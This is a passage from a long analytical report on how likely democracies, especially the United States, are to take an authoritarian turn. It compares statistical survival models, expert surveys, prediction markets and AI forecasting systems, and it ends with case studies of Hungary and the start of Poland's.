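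Treisman compares these with democracies that did fail. By the Polity model, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to become undemocratic than the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times more likely. Growth of about minus 62% would raise the American hazard to Chile's level, because at a hazard ratio of 0.92 per point of growth, lowering growth by 65 points multiplies the hazard by (1/0.92)^65, or about 226. The estimate assumes that growth has the same effect in a collapse worse than the Great Depression as in ordinary recessions. Chile's hazard in 1972 was still only 11%.

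Treisman also looked for the richest and oldest democracies that had ever failed. In a 2018 article for the political-science site Good Authority, he wrote that none had failed with an income per head above $22,000 or after lasting 65 years. The 2021 paper, which leaves out foreign occupations, puts the highest income at about $26,000 and the greatest age at about 52 years. The income figure rose because the later paper includes Hungary, which V-Dem and Freedom House both coded as failing in 2018. Income per head in the United States was $55,000 in the same data.

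The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still rates the American risk as extremely low. Treisman warns readers not to take the exact figures too seriously. The highest of the table's four estimates is 30,000 times the lowest, although all four come from the same method and nearly the same variables. Some of that gap is real, since losing "free" status is a much smaller change than ending competitive elections. But a yearly breakdown risk of one in five million for rich, old democracies, which is lower than most people's risk of being struck by lightning, is not believable for any political event.

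### What zero breakdowns can prove

No old, rich democracy in these datasets has broken down except under foreign occupation, so the models have no such case from which to learn how high the risk is. The record still sets an upper limit, by the 3/n rule of thumb, which has a short derivation. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to take the largest p for which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

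(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Data from the United States alone give a much higher limit on the hazard than the 0.3% for Western Europe and North America. By Polity's dating, the country had been a democracy for 218 years in 2018, so the limit is 3/218, or 1.4% a year. Its record without a breakdown is therefore compatible with the average hazard of all democracies since 1900.

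One common method for a central estimate, as opposed to an upper limit, counts half an event where none has occurred. For the roughly 1,000 country-years in Western Europe and North America since 1980, that gives 0.05% a year, which falls between Treisman's Polity and V-Dem figures. The count and the models therefore both give a central estimate of about one chance in 2,000 a year. But the count covers too few country-years to confirm that the risk is that low. Ruling out anything above 0.04% would take 7,500 country-years without a breakdown, and Treisman's Polity model uses only 3,656 in all, most of them from countries poorer or younger than the United States is now. The low figure therefore depends on extending a curve, fitted largely to those countries, to incomes at which no breakdown has occurred.

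The upper limit rises steeply if the trials are not independent. If the danger comes from something that reaches all rich democracies at about the same time, such as a method of weakening courts that leaders copy from one another, then 22 countries in one year are closer to one trial than to 22. In the extreme case, the record since 1980 is only 46 trials and the upper limit is about 6% a year. Few people would defend a figure that high, but it shows how much the reassuring result depends on the countries' risks being independent.

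### Why inequality may matter more than wealth

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, reached conclusions that seem to contradict the findings on income and age. They studied democratic erosion in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020, counting a country as eroding when its elected leader weakens both the checks from courts and legislatures and those from voters, the press and civil society. They took their cases from the political scientist Melis Laebens, who used V-Dem's ratings to find declines and then dropped any that the leader did not cause. This gave 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

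Inequality was the strongest economic predictor of democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has it all. Sweden, at 26.4, had a 4% chance of being in a state of erosion in a given year. The United States, at 38.4, had an 8.4% chance, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, had a 31% chance. Income per head had no effect until they controlled for the year, and then it had a weak protective effect. The age of a democracy made no detectable difference, even when they left out the United States.

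The 8.4% is the chance that a country is in an erosion spell in a given year, so a nine-year spell counts nine times. The chance that a new spell begins is much lower, because only 23 began in about 1,900 country-years, a little over 1% a year. Erosion also often stops short of an authoritarian turn.

The choice of countries widens the difference. Rau and Stokes left out democracies that fell to coups and kept only countries that stayed democratic throughout, except Venezuela, which eroded into autocracy. Their data therefore contain almost no breakdowns, so their study cannot show what causes them. The dataset they used to decide which countries stayed democratic still counts India as a democracy, although V-Dem does not. Treisman's models and those of Brownlee and Miao count a decline only when it crosses a set threshold. One factor may therefore predict which democracies erode while another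 predicts which break down, and the two findings would not conflict.

When Treisman modelled takeovers by elected leaders separately, higher income clearly lowered the risk in two of three datasets. This only partly supports the explanation that the studies disagree because coups have declined, and that wealth and age protect against coups but not against elected leaders. Wealth seems to make it harder for a leader to complete a takeover, even if it does less to prevent an attempt. But Boese and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that higher income helped countries avoid an episode of decline but did not help them once they were in one. The studies cover different periods and define decline differently, so the evidence does not yet show at which stage wealth protects.

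Their findings on inequality also conflict. In Treisman's models, inequality never had a statistically significant effect on breakdown, and most estimates suggested that more unequal democracies were safer. Rau and Stokes's link between inequality and erosion held in more than 100 versions of their model, including one that compared each country only with itself at different times. Schechtl (2025) nevertheless calls the research on this link inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes did test wealth, and the share held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than income inequality did.

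They also found that polarization, meaning hostility between supporters of rival parties, raised the risk of erosion. That result is weaker because it relies on a V-Dem measure that Treisman had examined and rejected. Experts who know a democracy collapsed are likely to remember its politics as divided. By this measure, the United States in 2020 was more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994.

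Sheri Berman's *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the wealth and inequality findings. The scholars who first linked wealth to democracy after the Second World War thought development sustained democracy by producing a large middle class, social mobility and political divisions that cut across one another, rather than through wealth itself. In countries where growth no longer has those effects, income stops being a good proxy for them. Berman thinks this describes the United States, which is more unequal than any other high-income country. If so, a model that relies on income will understate the risk there, and the error will be largest for the country with the highest income. Berman supports the argument with history and does not estimate how much larger the risk would be.

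### V-Dem's forecasts

Survival models usually include a few variables chosen from theory. Morgan, Beger and Glynn's *Varieties of Forecasts* (2019), written for V-Dem, instead used software to search a large dataset for variables that predict decline. It forecast the risk that each of 169 countries would drop at least one level on V-Dem's four-level scale of regime types within two years. Such a drop, which the paper calls an adverse regime transition, happens in about 4% of cases over any two-year period.

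V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a later version with more than 400 variables, including coups, armed conflicts and ethnic power relations. This version averages the forecasts of one regression model and two models that each combine many decision trees. To test the models, the project trained them on data up to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added another year of data and repeated the process.

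V-Dem scored the forecasts with two measures. AUC-ROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that declined than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, V-Dem's model scored 0.85, and Rau and Stokes's three-variable model scored 0.80 for erosion. AUC-PR is harder to do well on when events are rare, because false alarms lower it sharply. V-Dem's model scored 0.45 on this measure, against 0.04 for a forecast that gives every country the base rate.

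Both scores measure only how well the model ranks countries. They would stay the same if V-Dem doubled every probability, so they don't measure calibration, which is what someone needs to know to decide whether to prepare. Ferrari (2020), in *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, reports that three-quarters of the risk scores lay between 3.8% and 5.6%. Most countries therefore received a score close to the base rate, and the model's skill was in picking out the few at higher risk, such as Nicaragua at 10%.

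Treisman checked the forecasts for 2019 and 2020. Seven electoral democracies became autocracies by V-Dem's measure, and three of them were among the 20 that Morgan and colleagues had rated most at risk. Four liberal democracies lost that status, and three of them were on the equivalent list of 20. Treisman's simpler models identified four of the seven electoral democracies and all four liberal ones. V-Dem now counts 56 electoral and 31 liberal democracies. If the numbers were similar then, 20 countries drawn at random from each group would have included, on average, two or three of those that declined. With so few cases, the test cannot show that either model does better than chance, or which is better.

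The V-Dem forecasts also do not give the probability of an authoritarian turn, because the event they forecast includes both a shift from electoral to closed autocracy and a shift from liberal to electoral democracy. The share of countries that declined in a given year ranged from 1.4% to 10%, which is a further reason to doubt that countries' risks are independent.

### How the models fared against later events

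Treisman tested the survival models on a longer period by fitting them to data up to 1999 and predicting the number of democratic failures from 2000 to 2018. Models that used only income and state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its policies) came close for three definitions of democracy: 22 predicted and 22 actual failures for Polity, 24 and 22 for Freedom House, and 30 and 31 for the Lexical Index. For V-Dem, whose threshold for democracy this report uses to define an authoritarian turn, the model predicted 19 failures and 40 occurred. Adding growth, past breakdowns, democratic experience and the latest democracy score raised the V-Dem prediction to 46. Treisman takes this as evidence that most of the recent backsliding was to be expected, because many countries that were poor and had little experience of democracy had become democracies in the 1990s.

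That is a reasonable conclusion about the world total, but the total is weak evidence about countries like Germany or the United States. Most failures are in poorer democracies, so a model could predict the total exactly and still be badly wrong about rich ones.

Türkiye and Hungary are the best test of these models at higher incomes. Brownlee and Miao's estimates give a democracy with Türkiye's income at least a 97% chance of lasting 20 years, yet Türkiye's broke down. If 40 democracies that rich each had a 3% risk, however, one or two would be expected to break down in 20 years. A model is wrong if breakdowns happen more often than its probabilities imply, and two cases are too few to show that.

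The United States is a more serious problem for these models, because it lost V-Dem's liberal status in 2025. Treisman had modelled this outcome too, and found that the American hazard was extremely low on every measure and one of the lowest of any country. In Treisman's 2021 data, the richest country to have lost liberal status was Poland, with $25,000 per head, and the longest-standing liberal democracy to lose it was Portugal, after 44 years. The United States had more than twice Poland's income and had been a liberal democracy for over 50 years.

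The models may also have failed on breakdown in the United States, depending on who classifies the country. V-Dem still counted it as a democracy at the end of 2025, which would leave the low estimates intact. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt wrote in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (December 2025) that it had already become competitive authoritarian. If they are right, a breakdown occurred that Treisman's models had given a probability of well under 1 in 1,000 a year. Polity had made a similar judgment earlier. The Washington Post reported that Polity's American score fell from +10 in 2015 to +5 for 2020, below the minimum of +6 for a democracy. Treisman rejected that score as inconsistent with Polity's past practice. He may be right, but under a model that gives breakdown almost no chance, a coding error will always seem a likelier explanation than a real breakdown.

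Models fitted to past data also lose accuracy as the causes of instability change. According to PoliSciData's summary, *The Future is a Moving Target* (2020) by Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that forecasts of political instability got worse for later years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings. Older democracies' lower risk of breakdown may be an example. Scholars established this pattern when most breakdowns were coups, but Rau and Stokes found no such effect of age on erosion led by elected governments.

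Treisman's models raise a country's estimated risk of breakdown when its democracy score falls, because the previous year's score is one of the variables. In the V-Dem version, a fall of 0.1 on the electoral democracy index, about the size that V-Dem requires for an autocratization episode, multiplies the hazard by roughly 3.7. That would raise the American estimate from 0.07% to about 0.26% a year, or 6% over 25 years. The democracies that Boese and colleagues found in an episode broke down at a rate of 12.6% a year, about 50 times as often. Part of the gap is justified, since most of those countries were poorer or younger. The rest may arise because the model includes the level of the score but not the change in it, so a country that has held steady at 0.75 for decades gets the same multiplier as one that fell to 0.75 from 0.85 in a year.

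## Forecasts by political scientists, forecasting platforms and AI systems

A survival model uses only the variables its builders chose. People who follow politics can also consider things that no dataset records in time, such as a president's stated plans or a recent court ruling. Their probability estimates are useful only if they are well calibrated, and political scientists now have enough old forecasts about the United States to check this.

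### What political scientists expect by 2032

Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists at Dartmouth and other American universities, has asked academic colleagues to rate American democracy. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the group's 29th survey, which 568 political scientists answered between 10 and 27 July 2026. The group drew its mailing list from the faculties of American institutions represented on the programme of a 2024 political science conference, so the list includes many political scientists who don't study democratic breakdown.

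The experts gave American democracy an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 by April 2025, the lowest in the series. They recently gave Poland 63, Mexico 60 and the United Kingdom 83. They gave 47 to an invented "illiberal democracy", where elections are not fully competitive and judges are only partly independent.

The survey also asked which of four descriptions best fits the United States today, and how likely each is to fit in 2032.

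| Description | Experts who say it fits today | Mean probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, only moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The experts give a combined 35% for 2032 to the bottom two rows, which roughly match an authoritarian turn. About 42% of the experts already put the country in those rows, so part of the 35% reflects a belief that the turn has happened and will last. The 35% is therefore not the chance that a working democracy breaks down within six years. The hazard formula cannot convert it into a yearly risk, because the formula assumes the country is still a democracy at the start. On balance the experts expect a modest recovery.

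The experts also seem to use "unfair" broadly. In the same survey, 82% were confident that votes across the country would be counted as voters intended, and 81% thought elections were mostly or fully free of fraud and manipulation. Only 4% thought that district boundaries didn't systematically favour a party. Many of the experts who call elections tilted are probably thinking more of district maps than of vote counting. Gerrymandering can make a government harder to remove but still removable, so some of the 41% may be describing serious backsliding rather than an authoritarian turn.

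The experts' outlook depends heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. They expect to rate the country at 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if the winner is a Republican whom Donald Trump did not endorse, and 49 if Trump endorsed the winner. A rating of 49 would be a new low, close to that of the invented illiberal democracy. The 23-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is not an estimate of the winner's effect, because a Trump-endorsed candidate is more likely to win if somebody has tilted the election, and the experts' lower rating may partly reflect that possibility.

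### How pessimistic the experts have been

Andrew Little, who with Anne Meng had questioned whether democracy was declining worldwide, worked with Bright Line Watch to compare its experts' past forecasts with what happened. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 events with known outcomes that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as an election dispute leading to violence that killed more than ten people. About 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, and 22% happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

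The error was concentrated among the events that the median expert gave a 50% to 75% chance. The overall rate implies that only about one of these 13 events happened. Of the 16 events that the median expert put above 75%, 13 happened. Of the 40 put below 50%, one did, the indictment of Joe Biden's son Hunter.

Little corrected for this by fitting a curve that converts the median forecast into how often events with similar forecasts had happened. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), the correction lowered the estimated chance that the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention before a judge, from 50% to 14%. It lowered the estimate for imprisoning an American citizen abroad from 70% to 41%, and for altering or delaying official economic data from 80% to 65%.

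Such forecasts are usually scored by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts, uncorrected | 0.20 |
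| Median expert, uncorrected | 0.17 |
| 22% for every event | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 |

Little does not report the fourth row, which follows from the frequency of the events (0.22 × 0.78). By this score, the uncorrected median was no better than a forecaster who knew only how often bad events happen. That is a harsh benchmark, since nobody knew the frequency in advance. The last row overstates the experts' accuracy, because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events and reports no test on others. The experts can clearly tell likely events from unlikely ones, but their raw probabilities are too high.

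Among the experts, specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, though they still overstated the risk by almost 20 points. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings forecast only slightly better than chance.

Experts can be pessimistic about events and still rate democracy accurately. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for bias in 19 waves of the surveys and found none. Little found a modest link between pessimism and lower ratings. Experts whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic rated the country at 70 on average, compared with 65 for all experts. A steady bias of five points could not explain a fall of 14 points in five months.

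The correction does not directly apply to the 35% forecast for 2032, because Little's curve covers specific events with clear outcomes, while classifying the government in 2032 will itself require judgment. If the curve did apply, it would lower 35% to below 14%, the value it gives for a forecast of 50%.

### The Threat Index

Since December 2025 Bright Line Watch has also run the U.S. Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities and build a record of accuracy without betting money. The group chose 39 questions on elections, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks on power and the quality of public information. Each question asks whether an event will happen within a two-year period, either 2025–26 or 2027–28. One example is whether the losing presidential candidate will refuse to concede before the electors meet.

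Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) averages the probabilities across its questions, so a higher value means a greater expected threat. A $10,000 prize pool rewards accurate forecasts. The value for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025, fell from mid-December and settled at about 39% in early 2026.

By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still on the list for 2025–26 had happened. They include pardons for at least ten people affiliated with the president, a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt, and an attempt to revoke a naturalised citizen's citizenship for conduct after naturalisation. All five events that Metaculus forecasters had thought most likely happened, as did two they had put at 13% and 7%.

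The index does not give the probability of an authoritarian turn. It counts pardons for allies and the suspension of habeas corpus equally, and a country could see many of the events it counts and still vote its government out. The forecasters gave such pardons a 95% chance in 2027–28, while human and AI forecasts for the suspension of habeas corpus ranged from 4% to 11%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the blogger Scott Alexander likes the index but worries about who picks the questions. One question asks about companies that win government favours after spending money on a cryptocurrency linked to the president. That form of corruption has so far been Republican, so leaving it out would bias the list against Democrats. But outsiders can't tell whether the question writers searched as hard for forms of corruption that Democrats favour. The scores for 2021–24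 are even less reliable, because the question writers wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked which of the events had already happened. Alexander puts more trust in changes in the index over time, as long as the questions stay the same.

A commenter on the Metaculus announcement complained that the authors had listed things they expected the current administration to do. The commenter also objected that the index scores the Biden administration as not having overridden normal procedures to protect the president's family, even though prosecutors offered Hunter Biden a plea deal. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch has also criticised the Biden administration harshly, but agreed to reconsider calling the group nonpartisan.

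A fixed list can also miss new methods. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave the example of Ekrem İmamoğlu, a rival of Türkiye's president. His university cancelled his degree, and the constitution requires presidential candidates to have one. A list of obvious abuses drawn up in advance would probably not have included that.

### Experts, crowd and AI systems on the same questions

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked its experts six of the index's questions and compared their corrected forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd and three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All three AI systems have placed in the top ten of Metaculus tournaments with hundreds of human and AI entrants.

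The forecasts mostly agreed. For 2027–28, they ranged from 46% to 61% on whether the Justice Department will announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician, and from 13% to 30% on whether a journalist will face Espionage Act charges. They differed most on whether the president or another official will tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The crowd's forecast was 45%, while those of the experts and AI systems were between 11% and 24%.

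Across all 38 questions for 2027–28, the median AI forecast and the crowd's forecast had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the unresolved 2025–26 questions, the correlation was only 0.30, mostly because the AI systems and the crowd disagreed about what had already happened. Preseen and FutureSearch found that a former vice admiral's run for Congress had already met the terms of a question to which the crowd gave a 7% chance. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question, to which the crowd gave 13%. But the AI systems also made mistakes. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%, and Bright Line Watch did not accept that Preseen's evidence met the question's terms.

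Later events offer a small test of the September 2025 forecasts. The government has since tried to revoke a citizen's naturalisation over conduct after naturalisation, which Mantic had put at 18%, the corrected experts at 53% and the crowd at 60%. Bright Line Watch suggested that Mantic's low figures reflected its reliance on historical frequencies, which are low for a country with a stable past. Senior Justice Department officials have also overridden normal procedures to pursue a critic or opponent of the president. The crowd had put that at 67% and the corrected experts at 41%, while the experts' raw forecast of 70% was closer to the outcome. Two events are weak evidence, but Little's correction, which is based on earlier years, may go too far if the second Trump term is more dangerous than those years were.

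Metaculus forecasters have also been too pessimistic. They expected Bright Line Watch's experts to rate American democracy at 50 at the end of 2025, and Mantic expected 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the experts gave 60 when the survey opened and about 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president in early January.

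Most of these questions concern attempts, which often fail. The July survey therefore also asked what would follow if an attempt took place. If the Justice Department did go after a leading opposition politician, the experts thought charges would follow with a probability of 79% but a conviction by 2030 with only 7%. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of its success gives the risk that matters. By this method the experts put between 1% and 10% on each of four outcomes:

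- habeas corpus being suspended for at least a day;
- the government not carrying out a court order;
- the winner of an election not taking office after the loser refused to concede;
- a major-party nominee being kept off the ballot.

### What the platforms forecast

Several platforms host questions closer to an authoritarian turn. Traders bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the forecasts on 8 October 2025. A follow-up by other writers recorded them again on 5 March 2026.

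| Question about the United States | Platform | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's index stops calling it a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| Trump holds power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| Trump's second term ends "democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% | 23% |
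| V-Dem still calls it a liberal democracy when the term ends | Manifold | 61% | 40% |
| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 8% |

Manifold's liberal democracy question was at 10% in a June 2026 copy of the page of its creator, Siebe. By then V-Dem had downgraded the country to an electoral democracy, which is short of an authoritarian turn, and traders doubted that it would return to liberal democracy by the end of the term.

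The question in the first row comes closest. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those above 6 as democracies. A 17% chance over a little under four years works out to nearly 5% a year. That is about 70 times the highest of Treisman's model-based estimates for losing democratic status outright, but well below the 12.6% for democracies already in an autocratization episode. In October 2025 the forecast was 18% on Manifold's version of the question and 25% on Metaculus.

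Real-money traders expect the American score to fall but stay well above that line. According to Predict Market Cap's *Will the US fall below 7.80 during the Trump Administration* (2026), Kalshi's prices on 18 March 2026 implied a 96% chance that it would fall below 7.75 in at least one year up to 2028, and a 66% chance that it would fall below 7.50.

### Whether markets can price slow decline

The follow-up post, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), argues that none of these figures should count against expert opinion. Its main evidence is that the median forecast moved only three percentage points in five months, while the experts' rating of American democracy fell by 14 points. It attributes the markets' inaccuracy to money being locked up for years, the use of play money, which means forecasters lose little by being wrong, and confusing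 rules for deciding the outcome.

The comparison fails because its dates don't match. The experts' rating fell by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025, before the period in which the post tracked the markets. From September 2025 to early March 2026 the rating rose from 54 to 57, and most of the forecasts in the table also became slightly more favorable. A critic who replied to the post objected instead that a change in a probability can't be compared with a change on a 100-point quality scale. A country's rating can fall by 14 points while its chance of breakdown goes from 1% to 3%. The critic also noticed that the post gives the October price of the "democracy as we know it" market as 26%, when it was in the 40s.

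The argument about locked-up money has more to it, but it points the other way. Suppose the true chance of a breakdown is 1%, the market pays out in four years and a savings account pays 4% a year. Someone who bets against the breakdown when its price is q spends 1 − q and collects 1 with a probability of 99%. The bet beats the savings account only if

0.99 / (1 − q) > 1.04⁴ ≈ 1.17,

which requires q to be above 15%. The price of a 1% event could therefore stay at 10% for years, because nobody would profit by correcting it. With a true chance of 30%, the price could settle anywhere from about 26% to 40%. Locked-up money thus tends to make unlikely disasters look more likely. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, which the post itself cites, found the same pattern, with errors of about 5 to 11 points in markets more than 100 days from their end.

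The problem also does not affect every platform. Metaculus requires no stake, Manifold long lent its traders play money to make up for the wait until a market resolves, and Polymarket began paying 4% a year on some long-term positions in September 2025.

Vague rules are a more serious flaw. A former top trader on Manifold warned under the October post that many of its markets depend on whether the question's writer decides that democracy has ended, and that fairly common events might count. A suggestion to change the rules of the liberal democracy market moved its price by 18 points. The trader proposed asking instead whether Trump will be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, and expected a price under 5%. That question is clear, but it would miss an authoritarian turn under a successor.

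Even so, the experts' raw forecasts were too high by 23 points on average, more than twice the largest Intrade error, so the post's advice to prefer expert opinion does not follow. The post also reports that Democrats outnumber Republicans 8.5 to 1 among American political scientists, but gives this little weight. Corrected expert forecasts and well-defined Metaculus questions are better guides than raw expert opinion or a loosely worded market.

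### Vance's forecast after three years

In 2023 Vance forecast that most Western democracies would become dictatorships within a decade. Chris Billington created a Manifold market on the forecast, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic by 2034?*, which covers 30 countries. It resolves to yes if the Economist's index stops listing more than half of them as democracies in any edition up to 2033. Vance accepted the wording as a fair statement of the forecast and bet on it. Other traders have been far more sceptical, and one copy of the page shows a probability of 6%.

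None of the 30 countries had lost the label by the market's first yearly update, when Croatia was closest at 6.50. V-Dem's stricter classification counts one of them, Hungary, as an autocracy, but it already did so before Vance wrote. An even chance of breakdown over ten years implies a risk of 6.7% a year. If each of the other 29 countries had faced that risk, four or five should have broken down by the end of 2025, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%.

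This calculation assumes a constant and independent risk, but Vance described a movement that spreads across borders and must win elections before it can dismantle them. Under that account, many democracies could break down late in the period and at about the same time. Little time is left for this, however. Hungary took eight years to go from Viktor Orbán's election victory in 2010 to V-Dem's reclassification, and 16 countries would have to complete that process by 2033. Vance's argument also relied heavily on the growth of far-right parties, but a far-right party can win office without ending democracy. Giorgia Meloni, one of Vance's examples, has governed Italy since 2022, and V-Dem still counts the country as a democracy.

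Vance's forecast was much more accurate for the United States. *The Dictatorship Problem* considered a Republican victory in 2024 fairly likely and warned that Trump would strip career civil servants of their protection. Trump won, and his administration has since adopted a rule that allows it to remove that protection from up to 50,000 of them. But the post was badly overconfident as a forecast for the West, and 6% is probably still too high.

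### Forecasts over decades

The argument for building protective technology early needs forecasts that look a generation ahead, and few people have made any. In January 2025, 66 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy until 2030, 2040, and 2050?* put the chances at 82%, 73% and 60%. These imply a yearly risk of nearly 4% up to 2030, about 1.2% in the 2030s and 1.9% in the 2040s. V-Dem stopped classifying the US as a liberal democracy in its data for 2025. An event given an 18% chance should happen about one time in five or six, so one miss does not discredit the forecasters. The higher risk in the 2040s than in the 2030s is harder to explain, and the forecasters may simply have chosen round numbers.

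On another question, Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?*, 51 people gave a median forecast of 7.3, with a 25% chance of a score below 6.55 and a 6.5% chance of one below 5. The Economist's cutoff for a democracy lies between those two scores, so the forecast implies a chance of between 6.5% and 25% that its index will not class the country as a democracy in 2040. Metaculus recorded this forecast early in 2025, before most of the decline in expert ratings.

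Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades testing expert predictions, has one of the few datasets old enough to score forecasts of this length. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues examined judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as the time span grew.

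The study did not cover democratic breakdown, which resembles both of its subjects. Backsliding takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, as a weapons programme does, while a coup can be as sudden as the break-up of a state. Specialists may therefore add something to a 25-year forecast of backsliding, but the study gives no reason to trust them far beyond the next election or two. Little also notes that, in a study of existential risk, specialists were much more pessimistic than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

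A reasonable way to estimate the risk over 25 years is to use current forecasts for the next few years and historical rates for the rest. For the United States, this means starting with the 17% chance of losing the Economist's democratic label by 2030, then applying a constant annual rate for the next 21 years. At 0.05% a year, the central estimate for rich Western democracies, the chance of a turn within 25 years is 18%. It is 22% at 0.3%, the upper limit for that group, and 37% at 1.3%, the average for all democracies since 1900. Nearly all of the risk comes before 2030 at the lowest rate, and most of it does at the middle rate. At the highest rate, the later years add slightly more risk than the first four.

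## Case studies of recent turns and how much warning they gave

Rates and forecasts estimate the risk, but an engineer deciding whether to wait also needs to know how much time is left once the trouble becomes visible. Timelines of events in individual countries are the best evidence on that. Hungary's elected government dismantled democracy step by step, and a similar government in Poland lost power before it could finish. Venezuela's authoritarian turn came from the left. South Korea's president tried to seize power in one night. Scholars disagree about whether the United States has made an authoritarian turn.

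### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on its own. In July it passed an amendment that let the governing majority pick Constitutional Court judges without the opposition's agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive tax in October, parliament responded by taking away most of its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In December a new media law put broadcasters, newspapers and websites under a council made up entirely of Fidesz nominees.

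Hungary's new constitution took effect in January 2012, and the government used the changeover to end two officials' terms early. One was András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticised the government's plans for the judiciary. The other was the data protection commissioner, whose office the government replaced with a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting the commissioner's term short, but by then the new authority had been operating for more than two years.

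Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law, and in 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote. Its main laws against civil society came later. In 2017 parliament required foreign-funded groups to register as such and passed the law that drove the Central European University to Vienna. Nord and colleagues date Hungary's change to an electoral autocracy to 2018, though V-Dem did not publish that judgment until 2020.

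Orbán lost Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. Bateman and Carothers (2026), in *Why Orbán Lost and What Happens Next*, ask why a stacked electoral system did not save him. Part of the answer is that the system gives a large seat bonus to whichever party comes first. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski (2026) gives the figures in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*. In 2022, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote. In 2026, Péter Magyar's new Tisza party won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, while Fidesz won 26% of the seats with 38%. Turnout rose from about 70% to 79%. Langfitt (2026), in *Is the U.S. slipping into competitive authoritarianism*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, attributes Orbán's defeat to a poor economy, rampant corruption and a unified opposition.

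Magyar became prime minister on 9 May with the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had held. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, which keeps Orbán from returning to the post, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) reports that by the end of November the new government had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court. Many Hungarians support this, Michaela Hanson reports in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026), but analysts warn of a backlash.

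Hungarian voters removed their government eight years after V-Dem stopped calling the country a democracy, but it's not yet clear that democracy will return. As in 2010, a single party has a two-thirds majority and few checks on it, and at most one country, Bolivia, has fully recovered from a democratic decline that lasted more than a decade.

### Poland, 2015 to 2025

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the Polish presidency in May 2015 and a majority in parliament that October. Unlike Fidesz, it was far short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

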